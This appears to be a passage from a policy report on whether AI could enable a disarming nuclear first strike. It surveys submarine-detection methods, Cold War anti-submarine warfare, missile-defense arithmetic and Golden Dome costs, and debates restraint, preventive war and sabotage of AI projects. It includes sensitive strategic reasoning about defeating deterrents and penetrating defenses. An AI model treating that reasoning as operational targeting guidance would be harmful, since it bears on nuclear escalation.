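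A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and ordinary instruments can detect the distortion from about a kilometer away. Some researchers claim a range of 6 kilometers for newer quantum sensors. The signal weakens with the cube of distance, so doubling the range requires a sensor eight times as sensitive. These instruments could help confirm a submarine's position or monitor a narrow passage, but their range is too short for searching an ocean.

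Satellites are more worrying because they can search even when no one knows roughly where a submarine is. Radar can't detect a submerged submarine directly, but it can sometimes detect the faint pattern its wake leaves on the surface. The pattern is strongest when the submarine is shallow and fast, and missile submarines can usually stay deep and slow. Stefanick finds no evidence that radar satellites can reliably detect submarines operating this way without too many false alarms.

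Lidar, which measures reflected laser light, doesn't depend on the submarine's speed. Pimpale says it can find submarines within 200 meters of the surface and that China is working on a system to reach 500 meters. Stefanick calculates that a satellite would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second, which requires a laser of about 2 kilowatts. Any other object of similar size could cause a false alarm. Clouds block the laser completely. Pimpale replies that an attacker can wait for a clear day, but the sky must be clear over every submarine at once. Cloud covers the Taiwan Strait 50% to nearly 80% of the time. If four submarines were in equally cloudy places with independent weather, the chance of clear sky over all four at a given moment would be between 1 in 16 and about 1 in 625. Neither lidar nor radar can detect submarines through sea ice.

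Pimpale's most speculative candidate is the neutrino. A submarine's reactor emits neutrinos in huge numbers and no shielding can stop them, but they are very hard to detect. If a reactor emits 10¹⁸ neutrinos a second, the figure Pimpale uses, only about 800 would pass through each square centimeter each second at a distance of 100 kilometers. The sun sends more than 60 billion through the same area each second, though most have lower energies. One large detector in Japan needs about 50,000 tons of water to catch a useful number. Pimpale hopes that new physics will allow far smaller detectors, but no one has shown that this would work at the distances a submarine hunt requires.

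### What AI could add

AI could help pick out faint signals, combine evidence from different sensors, and run large numbers of cheap underwater drones. Better signal processing would extend the range of existing sonar, but a more sensitive program also mistakes more noise for submarines, so false alarms are as much of a problem here as in the search for missile trucks. Stefanick notes that when false alarms are dense enough, tracking software can lose real targets even with unlimited computing power.

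Combining sensors reduces false alarms if the sensors are prone to different errors. Suppose two independent sensors each raise a false alarm once in 1,000 tests. Both will do so in the same test only once in a million. But if each detects a real submarine half the time, both will detect it only a quarter of the time. Good software would recover some of the missed submarines by weighing faint evidence instead of requiring a detection from both sensors. But that requires sending much more raw data, and underwater links are slow and can be jammed.

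Large numbers of cheap drones could make the search much faster. Ten thousand searchers like the one in the earlier example could sweep 30 million square kilometers in 15 hours and have a 95% chance of finding a given submarine within about two days. Today's drones are far from capable of this. Sam Winter-Levy said in the 80,000 Hours interview that most have low endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances. A drone may also reveal itself by reporting what it finds. The defender can use drones more easily because it can recharge them near its own coast and has less need to keep them quiet.

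Defenders can also use decoys. A recording of a submarine played through an underwater loudspeaker may be enough to distract a searcher, and shallow water removes some of the high-frequency detail that would expose the imitation. The Russian design bureau Rubin says its Surrogat drone can imitate a submarine and travel more than 1,400 kilometers, but the drone's real performance is unknown.

Stefanick concludes that missile submarines are likely to remain reliable for second strikes for at least 20 years. Pimpale, writing in 2026, thinks AI could make enough of them visible within two to four years if it greatly speeds up the design and deployment of sensors. He expects a new class of submarine to take at least five to seven years even with very advanced AI, so the defender could not redesign its fleet in time. That comparison leaves out faster responses that don't require new submarines,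 such as deploying decoys, jammers and seabed sensors.

Two of their assumptions explain much of the disagreement. Stefanick expects the technology of both sides to improve in parallel. That might not hold if one state had a large lead in AI, though it would still have to deal with noise and false alarms. Stefanick also considers whether an attacker could keep track of submarines through a long crisis or war, whereas Pimpale imagines a surprise attack in peacetime, when only a few are at sea. Such an attack doesn't need months of tracking, because a single large depth charge could still reach a submarine ten minutes after a single sighting, as the table shows. The attacker would need to see all the submarines at sea at nearly the same time and have weapons close enough to strike immediately. No known system can do this, but it is a more plausible goal than making the oceans permanently transparent.

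A country with a few submarines in a shallow bastion has much more to fear from better satellites than the United States does. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that if AI could reliably locate missile submarines, their owners might lose confidence in their ability to retaliate, which would strengthen incentives to strike first.

### The Cold War record

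Early Soviet missile submarines were noisy, and their missiles had short ranges. To threaten the United States, they had to cross the Atlantic, usually through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The US Navy laid hydrophones on the seabed there as part of its Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS). In deep water, sound travels most slowly at a certain depth, and the water above and below bends sound back toward it. This channel let SOSUS detect submarines hundreds of miles away. SOSUS gave only a rough position, so aircraft and attack submarines then located them more precisely. In *The Third Battle*, Cote (2000) calls the years from 1960 to 1980 the "Happy Time" of American anti-submarine warfare.

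The advantage depended on three conditions, according to the blog post *Shadowing Soviet subs during the cold war*: Soviet submarines had to stay noisy, their crews had to remain unaware of how often the Americans followed them, and they had to keep patrolling the open sea. All three conditions weakened. Soviet submarines became quieter. John Walker, an American navy communications specialist, ran a spy ring for the Soviet Union from the late 1960s until 1985. Longer-range missiles allowed the submarines to stay in bastions close to home, where much of the water was too shallow for sound to travel as it did in the Atlantic.

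The United States adapted by towing hydrophones behind ships and intercepting Soviet communications, sometimes by tapping undersea cables. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, argue that these efforts worked far better than most scholars had recognized, leaving Soviet second-strike forces correspondingly more vulnerable. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were." He said an American attack submarine followed each Soviet missile submarine at sea.

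This is strong testimony, but it comes from someone who took part in the hunt, and it covers only one ocean. The classified record may hold stronger evidence, or evidence of failures. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praises Long and Green's research but expects critics to object to how often they write "likely" and "could have". No war tested whether the Navy could have sunk the submarines it was following before they fired their missiles. The Soviet Union also had more than a thousand missiles in silos, so losing its submarines would not have disarmed it.

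In the 1980s the US Navy openly threatened these submarines. *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (Perse, 1986) records that American officials often said the Soviet Union already expected Western forces to attack its missile submarines. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1985) reports that Admiral James Watkins, the chief of naval operations, thought the Soviet Union would probably keep these submarines under the Arctic ice as a reserve. In January 1986 Watkins published *The Maritime Strategy*, which said American attack submarines would enter the bastions and hunt the missile submarines there throughout a war, including its conventional phase.

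Supporters argued mainly that the threat would keep Soviet attack submarines at home as guards, away from the ships carrying troops and supplies to Europe, and that sinking missile submarines would shift the nuclear balance and might persuade Moscow to end the war. Critics feared that a government losing its submarines might fire the missiles it still had.

The navy is less able to carry out such a plan today. It had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in 2022. The newest Russian submarines may be nearly as quiet as American ones. In 2018 a retired naval intelligence officer told Congress that the United States could not be highly certain of finding China's missile submarines at the start of a crisis.

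### Abilities that work only in secret

After the Walker ring and the move to the bastions, the navy had less to lose by announcing its intentions than it would have had in the 1960s, but it still kept its methods secret. *Conceal or Reveal?*, a later article by Green and Long, examines this kind of choice. A government can use a military capability to influence a rival in peacetime only if the rival knows about it, but some capabilities stop working once the rival learns of them and responds. Whether to reveal one depends on how easily the government could replace it and how well the rival could counter it.

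A state that wants to forgo a way of tracking submarines will find it hard to trade if the rival can defeat it once they learn of it. The United States could not have offered to remove its taps from Soviet cables without telling Moscow that the taps existed, and Moscow could then have removed them itself without giving anything in return. Disclosing the taps would at least have been a convincing sacrifice, because the United States could not have taken the disclosure back. But it would not have shown that there were no other taps.

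A rival may keep worrying about a capability long after it is gone. Even after the Soviet Union dissolved, Russians without access to classified information could not tell whether the United States could still trail their missile submarines. When an American and a Russian attack submarine collided off Murmansk in 1992, the Russian analyst Eugene Miasnikov thought the accident raised that question, according to a reply by the American ambassador Linton Brooks, a former submarine commander.

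AI could make this problem worse because some of the most useful advances would be in software. Pimpale suggests that a state might secretly adapt a communications network such as Starlink to detect radar echoes from submarine wakes. Secrecy would delay countermeasures, but the state could not threaten a rival with an ability it kept secret, so it could benefit only by attacking. Revealing the ability might win concessions without a war, but it would also give the rival a reason to hide its submarines better.

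### Sanctuaries and limits on the hunt

During the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced agreements in 1972 and 1979, arms control specialists discussed several ways to protect missile submarines. The superpowers could set aside *sanctuaries*, areas of sea that the other side's anti-submarine forces would not enter. They could also ban the trailing of missile submarines, cap the number of attack submarines, or restrict large active sonar systems. The SALT agreements limited missiles on submarines but not the means of hunting those submarines.

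The biggest obstacle was that navies also had to hunt attack submarines. In a European war, NATO would have depended on ships crossing the Atlantic, and Soviet attack submarines could have sunk them. The sonar, aircraft and submarines that protected those ships could also find missile submarines. A cap on these forces low enough to protect the Soviet deterrent might have left the convoys exposed. Attack submarines could also have sheltered in a sanctuary meant for missile submarines.

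Geography made an equal bargain difficult. Soviet bastions lay in a few seas near home, where a sanctuary would have formally granted the Soviet navy the protection it was already trying to achieve. American submarines relied on roaming huge areas and gained little from a promise to leave part of the ocean alone. The United States was also ahead in tracking submarines and would have been giving up that advantage.

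Both sides would also have had difficulty verifying the agreement, because a quiet attack submarine might have entered a sanctuary undetected. A navy that could detect every intruder would have had much less need for a sanctuary.

Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START arms treaty for the United States, revived the idea in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021). She expects satellites, other sensors and AI analysis to make mobile missiles and submarines vulnerable to detection within 20 to 25 years. She thinks the major nuclear powers will lose the ability to hide these weapons at about the same time, which she calls "transparency parity", and would then share an interest in protecting their second-strike forces. She acknowledges that destroying a large mobile force would still be extraordinarily difficult.

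Gottemoeller suggests that governments declare second-strike forces off limits as targets. They could also exchange information about those forces, discuss ways to make them safer, improve emergency communications between leaders, and look for verifiable limits on the technologies and weapons that threaten second-strike forces. She concedes that the history of technology control is discouraging and that limits on hardware will not be enough when so much depends on software. No nuclear powers have made such an agreement.

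Her reasoning fits a world of roughly equal competitors better than one with a clear leader in AI. A leader whose own submarines were still hidden would have less reason to bargain, and its rivals would have more to fear. A declaration about targets would be easy to reverse, because it would leave the sensors in place. She also suggests that the old rule against interfering with satellites that monitor treaties should cover the new sensor networks. If those networks were also searching for submarines, the rule might forbid the jamming that helps a defender's submarines survive.

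The scholar David Logan, whom Stefanick quotes, suggests that the United States might limit anti-submarine operations against China's missile submarines to reduce the risk of nuclear escalation, even if that meant giving up some of its conventional advantage. But the commander of American forces in the Pacific told Congress in 2018 that an armed Chinese missile submarine was a capability that "must be countered". Such limits would also be harder to observe in a war over Taiwan, because American crews would be hunting Chinese attack submarines, often in or near the same waters.

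A narrower limit might be easier to check. Two states could agree not to use powerful active sonar near each other's bastions, and they would probably hear a violation because active sonar is audible far beyond the distance at which it can find a submarine. This would make a broad search of a bastion harder, but it would not stop an attack submarine from waiting silently outside a port.

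## Missile defense against a weakened retaliation

A first strike that misses a single submarine may leave the victim with more than a hundred warheads. An attacker could accept that only if it expected to shoot down nearly all of them, which no existing missile defense could do. But a defense too weak to stop a full Russian or Chinese attack might still stop most of the warheads that survived a first strike. A state with a large lead in AI might also be able to build a better defense for less money.

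### Three stages of flight

A long-range missile's flight has three phases. The first is the *boost phase*, when the engines are burning. It lasts three to five minutes on most current intercontinental missiles. The flame is easy to see, and a hit during this phase stops every warhead and decoy on board, but the interceptor has to arrive before the engines stop. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) calculates that an interceptor on land, at sea or on an aircraft must usually start within about 500 kilometers of the point where it meets the missile. Russia and China can launch from much farther inland, where only interceptors in orbit could reach the missiles in time.

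In the *midcourse phase*, the warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. That leaves time for several interception attempts, and a few bases can protect a whole continent. But by then the missile may have released several warheads and many decoys. With no air to slow it, a balloon decoy follows the same path as a much heavier warhead.

The *terminal phase* is the last minute or less, after the warhead re-enters the atmosphere. Air strips away the light decoys, but only about 10 seconds before the explosion. Pimpale describes the Sprint, an American interceptor designed in the 1960s for this phase that reached ten times the speed of sound in under five seconds. Each battery covered so little ground that a large city might have needed several.

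Ground-based Midcourse Defense is the only system deployed to defend the continental United States against intercontinental missiles. It has 40 interceptors in Alaska and 4 in California. Each interceptor releases a *kill vehicle*, which destroys a warhead by steering into it. The interceptors hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests since 1999.

### Several shots at each warhead

A defender can make up for unreliable interceptors by firing several at the same warhead. If each of k interceptors has a chance p of destroying it, and their successes and failures are independent, the chance that the warhead gets through is

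leakage = (1 − p)^k

The table applies this to the 44 American interceptors, using 55% for p.

| Shots per warhead | Leakage | Warheads covered | Average number that get through | Chance of stopping them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 44 | 20 | almost zero |
| 2 | 20% | 22 | 4.5 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 4% | 11 | 0.45 | 63% |
| 5 | 2% | 8 | 0.15 | 86% |

Firing four interceptors at each warhead reduces the chance that it gets through to about 4%, but the interceptors then run out after 11 warheads. Pimpale traces the 97% success rate that President Trump claimed in 2017 to this kind of calculation. Even if that rate were right for one warhead, a single submarine may carry 10 to 20 missiles with up to eight warheads each.

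The same formula shows why a first strike helps the defense so much. Suppose an attacker has 200 interceptors of this quality and its rival has 400 warheads. If the rival fires them all, the interceptors destroy about 110 and 290 arrive. If a first strike has destroyed nine-tenths of the arsenal, the attacker can fire five interceptors at each of the remaining 40 warheads, and on average fewer than one arrives. A tenfold cut in the rival's warheads therefore reduces the number that arrive almost 400-fold.

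A rival therefore has reason to see a missile shield as part of an offensive force, even if the other side built it for a different purpose. The United States says its current system is meant to stop North Korean missiles. It also has ships that carry a smaller interceptor, the SM-3 IIA, which destroyed an intercontinental-range target in a 2020 test under highly favorable conditions. The American Physical Society notes that, with hundreds of these at sea, the United States could have far more interceptors than China would be likely to have missiles after a first strike. James Miller, a former under secretary of defense, warned in 2019 that China would respond by greatly enlarging its arsenal and that Russia would resist further reductions.

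### Decoys and shared failures

The leakage formula is too optimistic because interceptors often miss for the same reason. If the radars and software mistake a balloon for a warhead on the first shot, they will probably do so again on the second.

Aluminum-coated balloons can look like warheads to radar and infrared sensors. The side firing the missiles can also put the real warhead inside a balloon so that it looks like a decoy. A defender that cannot tell warheads from decoys has to shoot at every object. If one warhead travels with ten convincing balloons, firing four times at each of the 11 objects would use up all 44 American interceptors.

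A hidden design flaw has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared fault makes every interceptor miss, and that the average success rate is still 55%. A warhead then has a 12% chance of getting past four shots instead of 4%, and extra shots cannot reduce that chance below 10%.

The test record can't rule out such faults. With only twenty tests, the true success rate, even under test conditions, could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 77%. If four independent shots were fired at each warhead, between 0.3% and 21% of warheads would get through. The conditions were also easy. The Physical Society found that only two tests used targets imitating warheads from intercontinental missiles, and none involved several missiles arriving together. The organizers timed every successful test so that the sun lit the target against a dark background. When they included decoys, they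 made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to look for the difference.

A nuclear-armed state can also blind the defense's radars. A one-megaton explosion 400 kilometers up would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 kilometers wide that the large radars tracking incoming warheads could not see through. A retaliating state might use one of its few surviving warheads this way to get the others through.

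The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome: A Scientific Assessment* rejects Israel's success against Iranian missiles, which supporters of missile defense sometimes cite, as evidence that a national shield would work. In April 2024 about 60 Iranian ballistic missiles stayed on course for Israel, and Israeli and American defenses probably stopped 60% to 80% of them. That limited the damage from conventional explosives, but at the same rate 12 to 24 of 60 nuclear warheads would have got through. Iran had also given advance warning, and its missiles flew less than half as fast as intercontinental warheads.

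### Interceptors in orbit

Destroying missiles in the boost phase avoids most of the trouble with decoys, and interceptors in orbit can pass over any country. But a satellite low enough to be useful circles the Earth in about an hour and a half, so at any moment most of a constellation is out of range of a given launch site.

The Physical Society calculates that few interceptors would be in range of a Hwasong-15, a liquid-fueled North Korean missile. The defender needs about 65 seconds to detect the launch and work out where the missile is going. The missile's engines burn for 289 seconds, and the interceptor has to hit it by second 285. At a top speed of 4 kilometers a second, an interceptor can reach missiles up to about 1,000 kilometers away. A circle of that radius covers about 0.6% of the Earth's surface, so if interceptors were spread evenly, only about one in 160 would be in range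 at any moment.

Solid-fueled missiles burn faster. The Hwasong-18 finishes in about 170 seconds, which leaves much less time to reach it. If an interceptor's reach falls by half, the area it covers falls to a quarter, and the defender needs four times as many. The Physical Society's estimates fit this pattern:

| Missiles launched together | Interceptors needed if they fire at once | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
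|---|---|---|
| 1 liquid-fueled | 400 | 500 |
| 10 liquid-fueled | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 solid-fueled | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 solid-fueled | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These are minimum figures, which assume a single shot at each missile and no defense of Alaska or many northern American cities. The number of interceptors needed grows in proportion to the number of missiles launched at once, because each interceptor works only once and those elsewhere in orbit can't arrive in time.

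The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) describes a system that includes 7,800 interceptors in space. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, these interceptors could engage only 10 targets at once. One submarine could fire more than 10 missiles, though it might not fire them all at once.

Pimpale assumes a much larger constellation of about 100,000 interceptors, based on 10,000 to stop one missile, multiplied by ten for a submarine's salvo. But he also says that a submarine fires about one missile a minute, which would reduce the number needed. The Physical Society calculates that fresh interceptors move into place within about 200 seconds, and a submarine would launch only about four missiles in that time. A faster salvo, or several submarines firing from the same area, would again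 require the larger number.

The figures for North Korea don't apply directly to Russia. The Physical Society's interceptors would travel no farther north than about 45 degrees latitude, because North Korea lies south of that line. They could not reach missiles rising from the Barents Sea, where Russian submarines patrol. Covering the Arctic would require other orbits and probably many more interceptors.

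The cost estimates are even further apart. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that its whole system, including ground-based defenses, would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. About 60% of that would go to the 7,800 space-based interceptors, or roughly $90 million each. Pimpale's constellation would cost about $20 billion, or $200,000 per interceptor. The Budget Office includes two decades of development and upkeep, while Pimpale counts only building and launching the interceptors once, but that can't account for most of the more than 400-fold difference in cost per interceptor.

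Half of Pimpale's $20 billion pays for launches at $100 a kilogram, a price he hopes reusable rockets will reach. At today's price of about $1,600, launching 100,000 interceptors of one metric ton each would cost $160 billion. The other half pays for the interceptors, assuming AI brings the price of each down to $100,000. In 1988 a government estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, an earlier plan for interceptors in orbit, implied a price of about $0.9 million to $1.5 million each in today's money. At those prices and today's launch costs, the constellation would cost $250 billion to $310 billion, well under half of what the United States spends on defense in a year. If the old estimate was sound, a superpower could afford the constellation without AI. The Budget Office's figures suggest that the estimate was far too low. No one has built such a system, so there are no actual costs to settle the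 question.

### What AI could change

AI could help most with telling warheads from decoys, managing the battle and making interceptors cheaper.

Sensors on current kill vehicles detect the warhead and the objects around it as points of light about a minute before impact, and can't make out their shapes until the last few seconds. Better software could combine this sensor data with radar data from the previous 20 minutes and pick out small differences in temperature or spin. But if the warhead is inside a balloon, and the balloons around it are equally warm and spin the same way, the sensors may record no difference for the software to find. Pimpale therefore suggests hitting each object with a laser pulse, which would boil off a little of the surface and push a light balloon slightly off course but hardly move a heavy warhead. American researchers studied the idea in the 1980s but never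 put such a laser into service.

Battle management means deciding which interceptor should attack which missile while the missiles are still rising. The Physical Society estimates that removing a 30-second pause for a decision would cut the constellation needed against ten solid-fueled missiles from 36,000 interceptors to 16,000. A reliable AI system could save much of that time, but it would do so by firing before a person could check the warning. A false alarm could then send interceptors toward Russian or Chinese territory, perhaps in the middle of a crisis.

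Pimpale expects AI to reduce the cost of a ground-based interceptor from about $70 million to $3 million, mainly by automating design and engineering. He doubts that AI would greatly reduce the cost of the silo, which adds another $21 million and consists largely of concrete and manual labor. The defender could engage more targets from each silo by fitting dozens of small kill vehicles on one interceptor. He thinks such a force could very probably stop 20 missiles with 16 warheads each. At the present success rate, the defender would need about eight independent shots at each of the 320 warheads, or some 2,560 kill vehicles, to bring the average number that get through below one. If each interceptor carried 20 kill vehicles, 128 interceptors would be enough. If every warhead also had ten convincing decoys, the defender would need more than 1,400 interceptors.

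Some of the limits are physical, and AI can't remove them. Enemy missiles burn only briefly, satellites in low orbit can't stay over one spot, and space has no air to slow decoys. Cheaper manufacturing lets a defender make up for the satellites' movement by putting enough interceptors in orbit that some are always within range. Short burn times are harder to overcome this way, because a rival can build faster-burning missiles, which reduces the reach of every interceptor already in orbit.

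Building the defense would also take time. Pimpale allows three to five years with strong AI, while the Physical Society expects a decade or more for a constellation designed in the usual way. Pimpale concedes that no one could disguise tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit or large new fields of silos. A rival would see a national shield going up and could add warheads and decoys before it was finished, whereas a better way of tracking submarines might stay secret until the day of an attack. Missile defense is therefore the hardest part of a disarming strike to prepare by surprise, and probably the easiest to give up in a way others could check.

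### Golden Dome

The United States is trying to build a much larger shield. On January 27, 2025, President Trump ordered an "Iron Dome for America", which he soon renamed Golden Dome. *Dome of Delusion* (Moric, 2025) describes its goal as defending the country against ballistic, hypersonic and advanced cruise missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". The first two terms cover Russia and China. The Biden administration's 2022 policy had relied on nuclear deterrence against those two countries and reserved missile defense for smaller threats. Congress, however, had already removed the word "limited" from its description of the threat in 2016.

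In May 2025 Trump announced that he had chosen a design for Golden Dome, with interceptors and sensors on land, at sea and in space. He promised it would cost $175 billion and be working before he left office, according to Science News' *Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ plan has a major obstacle*. A year later, the Pentagon expected to spend about $185 billion over ten years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. The Budget Office's estimate of $1.2 trillion over 20 years is for a system its analysts devised from the goals in the order. They called the long-term cost of the Pentagon's own design "impossible to estimate" because the Pentagon had published so little about it, Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026) reports. Even the analysts' system might not stop a major attack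 by Russia or China.

The space layer may never be built. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, told Congress in April 2026 that boost-phase interceptors would not go into production if they proved unaffordable. Defense One (2026) reports that leaving out the space-based interceptors would reduce the Budget Office's estimate to $448 billion. The remaining layers would have to intercept warheads after the missiles had released their decoys. In April 2024 the Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin to build a new ground-based interceptor for that task, and it hopes to have the first ones ready in 2028. Each will carry several kill vehicles, but the planned purchase of 31, including 10 for testing, averages more than half a billion dollars per interceptor.

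Supporters of missile defense argue that the United States was wrong to leave itself exposed to Russian and Chinese missiles. *Defending America* (Trachtenberg, 2025) criticizes the Obama administration for renouncing defenses against the two countries in the belief that both would become more cooperative. *A Missile Defense Review for the United States* (Peters, 2025) says that Russia and China are building missiles to constrain America's "freedom of action". On this view, missile defenses would keep either country from using the threat of a few missiles to stop the United States from defending an ally.

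That is a reasonable aim, and a shield able to stop ten missiles would serve it. But a rival that expected to have only ten or twenty missiles left after a first strike would see the same shield as a threat to its whole deterrent. Peters wants the United States to be free to act without fear of retaliation, but Russia and China rely on that fear to protect themselves. Even if the United States intended only to resist blackmail, its rivals would still have to consider what else the shield would allow.

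Russia and China were preparing for better American defenses well before Golden Dome. President Putin has announced several weapons designed to get past them, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, an underwater drone called Poseidon, and the Sarmat, a very large missile with room for many warheads and decoys. In 2021, China reportedly tested a weapon that entered orbit and then released a maneuvering glider. The Pentagon says the Chinese military justifies its work on decoys, jammers and multiple warheads as necessary to overcome American and other missile defenses.

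Many of these exotic weapons might not survive a first strike. Pimpale points out that a weapon that enters orbit, like the one China reportedly tested, needs a rocket too large for a truck or submarine, so it would probably have to sit in a silo that the attacker could target. He also expects a first strike to destroy most of the submarines that would launch Poseidon. After a disarming attack, a rival would depend mainly on ordinary missiles launched from its surviving trucks and submarines. Adding warheads and decoys to those missiles would do more to preserve its second strike than most of the exotic weapons would.

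Golden Dome's uncertain design gives rivals little reassurance. As the Physical Society observes, a defense against nuclear missiles offers decisive protection only once it is nearly perfect, but it fuels an arms race from the start. New missiles and submarines take years to build, so Russia and China must make plans before they know whether Guetlein finds the space interceptors affordable. They have to plan against the shield the order describes, even if Congress pays for a much smaller one.

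## Why a leading state might forgo these capabilities or refuse to

Rivals react to a disarming capability years before it works, as Russia and China have reacted to American missile defense. Some of those reactions would endanger the leading state, which gives it a self-interested reason to forgo the capability. The leading state also has reasons to want the capability, since no government can be sure that deterrence will hold or that its rivals will show similar restraint.

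### Four forms of forgoing

A state can forgo a capability by not researching it, not building it, not deploying it or not using it. The table applies these four options to satellites that would detect submarines by their wakes.

| Form | What the leading state leaves undone | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Not researching | Work on detecting wakes from orbit | General skill in AI and radar |
| Not building | Making the satellites | Software and designs |
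| Not deploying | Launching them | Finished satellites in storage |
| Not using | Attacking the submarines | A working system in orbit |

A promise not to use a working system reassures a rival least, because the leader could break it within minutes. If the leader has not built the system, the rival probably has a year or two of warning, which is Pimpale's minimum estimate for new satellites even with very capable AI. Not researching the system should give the longest warning, but a navy that has never studied submarine wakes can't tell whether a rival could use them to find its submarines.

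A large lead in AI blurs these distinctions. If AI could design a tracking system in weeks, a state that had never researched one would be only weeks behind a state with finished designs. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) define restraint as a decision not to threaten a rival's survival even after acquiring AI that would make doing so easy. They treat avoiding such an advantage as a separate policy.

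### How a frightened rival could harm the leader

Patell and Guest argue that restraint may serve American interests better than the ability to overpower China or Russia, if restraint makes *preventive war* less likely. Such a war, started to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, would be very damaging to the United States even if it won. They point out that the United States sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

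The argument assumes that the rival expects to lose its deterrent, but the political scientist James Fearon doubts that it would have good reason to expect this. In a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he argues that AGI will provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defense, for much the same reasons that Winter-Levy and Lalwani give. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* considers a more exotic attack, in which miniature drones set off small explosions to block missile launchers. Even this attack would probably leave dozens of usable warheads.

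A rival's leaders may not find this convincing. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, stresses that they will act on what they believe about AI, whether or not they are right. They may also underestimate the threat. If the leading state improves its submarine tracking in secret, the rival may not react, and fear of a reaction then gives the leading state no reason to stop.

A rival that feels threatened might rely more on launch on warning. A false alarm could then lead it to launch an attack that kills millions of people in the leading state. Launch on warning would also undo much of the leader's advantage, as the invented example in the first section showed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that even unfounded fears of a first strike might make states quick to fire in a crisis. But a rival without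 reliable warning sensors may decide against launch on warning because it considers the risk of an accident worse than the risk of an attack.

It might also delegate launch authority to officers in the field or to a machine. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" as a precedent. They add that adversaries can manipulate current AI systems, so a government that automated its launch decisions would take on a new risk. Several governments have given assurances against automated launch, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* expresses doubt that leaders would hand the decision to a machine. Delegation to officers seems more likely, since it requires no new technology and leaves people in charge.

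The rival can also build more weapons. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, argue that a state needs a force that can retaliate after any attack, and that anything beyond this signals offensive intent and invites countermeasures. The leader could end up facing a larger arsenal than the one it set out to neutralize. This wouldn't happen if the rival couldn't afford the weapons, or if AI let the leader build interceptors faster than the rival could build missiles.

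These arguments support forgoing the capabilities only if doing so would change what the rival does. China may want more missiles for status, or to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan, in which case it would build them even if the United States held back. Patell and Guest reply that restraint only has to keep the rival's fear below the point at which it would start a war, and only until the rival catches up or finds some other source of strength.

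### The dispute over preventive war

Hendrycks and colleagues, whose *Superintelligence Strategy* describes the "strategic monopoly" discussed earlier, expect rivals to attack any aggressive bid for dominance through AI. The attacks could range from covert cyber operations to strikes on data centers. They think AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, and that a state would risk its own survival by letting a rival finish one.

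Burdette and Demelash (2025), two RAND researchers, reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They set out the political factors that push states toward preventive war, applied them to three scenarios, and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. They also found that a state would be more likely to go to war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one, so the leader may be the more likely attacker. The only nuclear monopoly in history, which the United States held until 1949, ended without such a war.

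Other work gives reasons to doubt that war is likely. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even a perfect intelligence would be unlikely to win easily, because enemies adapt and battlefields remain difficult. Leaders who understood this would have little reason to attack first. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* observes that uncertainty could make a rival's AI seem more frightening, or could discourage leaders from taking huge risks against a danger they can't measure.

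A rough calculation shows how much depends on the rival's beliefs. Patell and Guest identify three things it might doubt: that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States will obtain one, and that Washington would use it to threaten the rival's survival. Call the probabilities p, q and r. If s is the chance that a preventive attack succeeds, L the loss the rival fears and C the cost of attacking, an attack is worthwhile when

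s × p × q × r × L > C

If all four probabilities are 50%, the attack is worthwhile for the rival only if the harm it suffers as a result is less than about 6% of the loss the attack might prevent. If all four are 90%, the limit rises to about 66%. A nuclear war could harm the rival as much as the disaster it feared, so it would fail this test at any probability. A cyberattack that drew no retaliation could pass it easily.

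This resolves part of the disagreement, because Hendrycks and colleagues mainly predict sabotage, while Burdette and Demelash estimate the chance of war. They still disagree about how often sabotage would lead to war. The formula also assumes that a government weighs its losses calmly. A regime that expected to be overthrown might care more about its own survival than about its population, and Patell and Guest think an adversary could accept a risk of nuclear war to protect its sovereignty.

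Different forms of forgoing also affect different terms in the formula. If the leader visibly builds no weapons for a disarming strike, the rival has reason to lower q. A promise not to use such weapons can lower only r, which depends on the leader's intentions and is much harder to observe.

Public debate about AI can also raise these probabilities. The newsletter Import AI, discussing a later version of the RAND paper, says that AI experts may make preventive attacks more likely if they convince officials that AI will transform the world, but that keeping officials ignorant seems irresponsible.

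### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues call their proposed balance "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. Each state would refrain from bidding for dominance because it expected its rivals to wreck the project. A leading state might then forgo the most dangerous AI research without having to trust its rivals.

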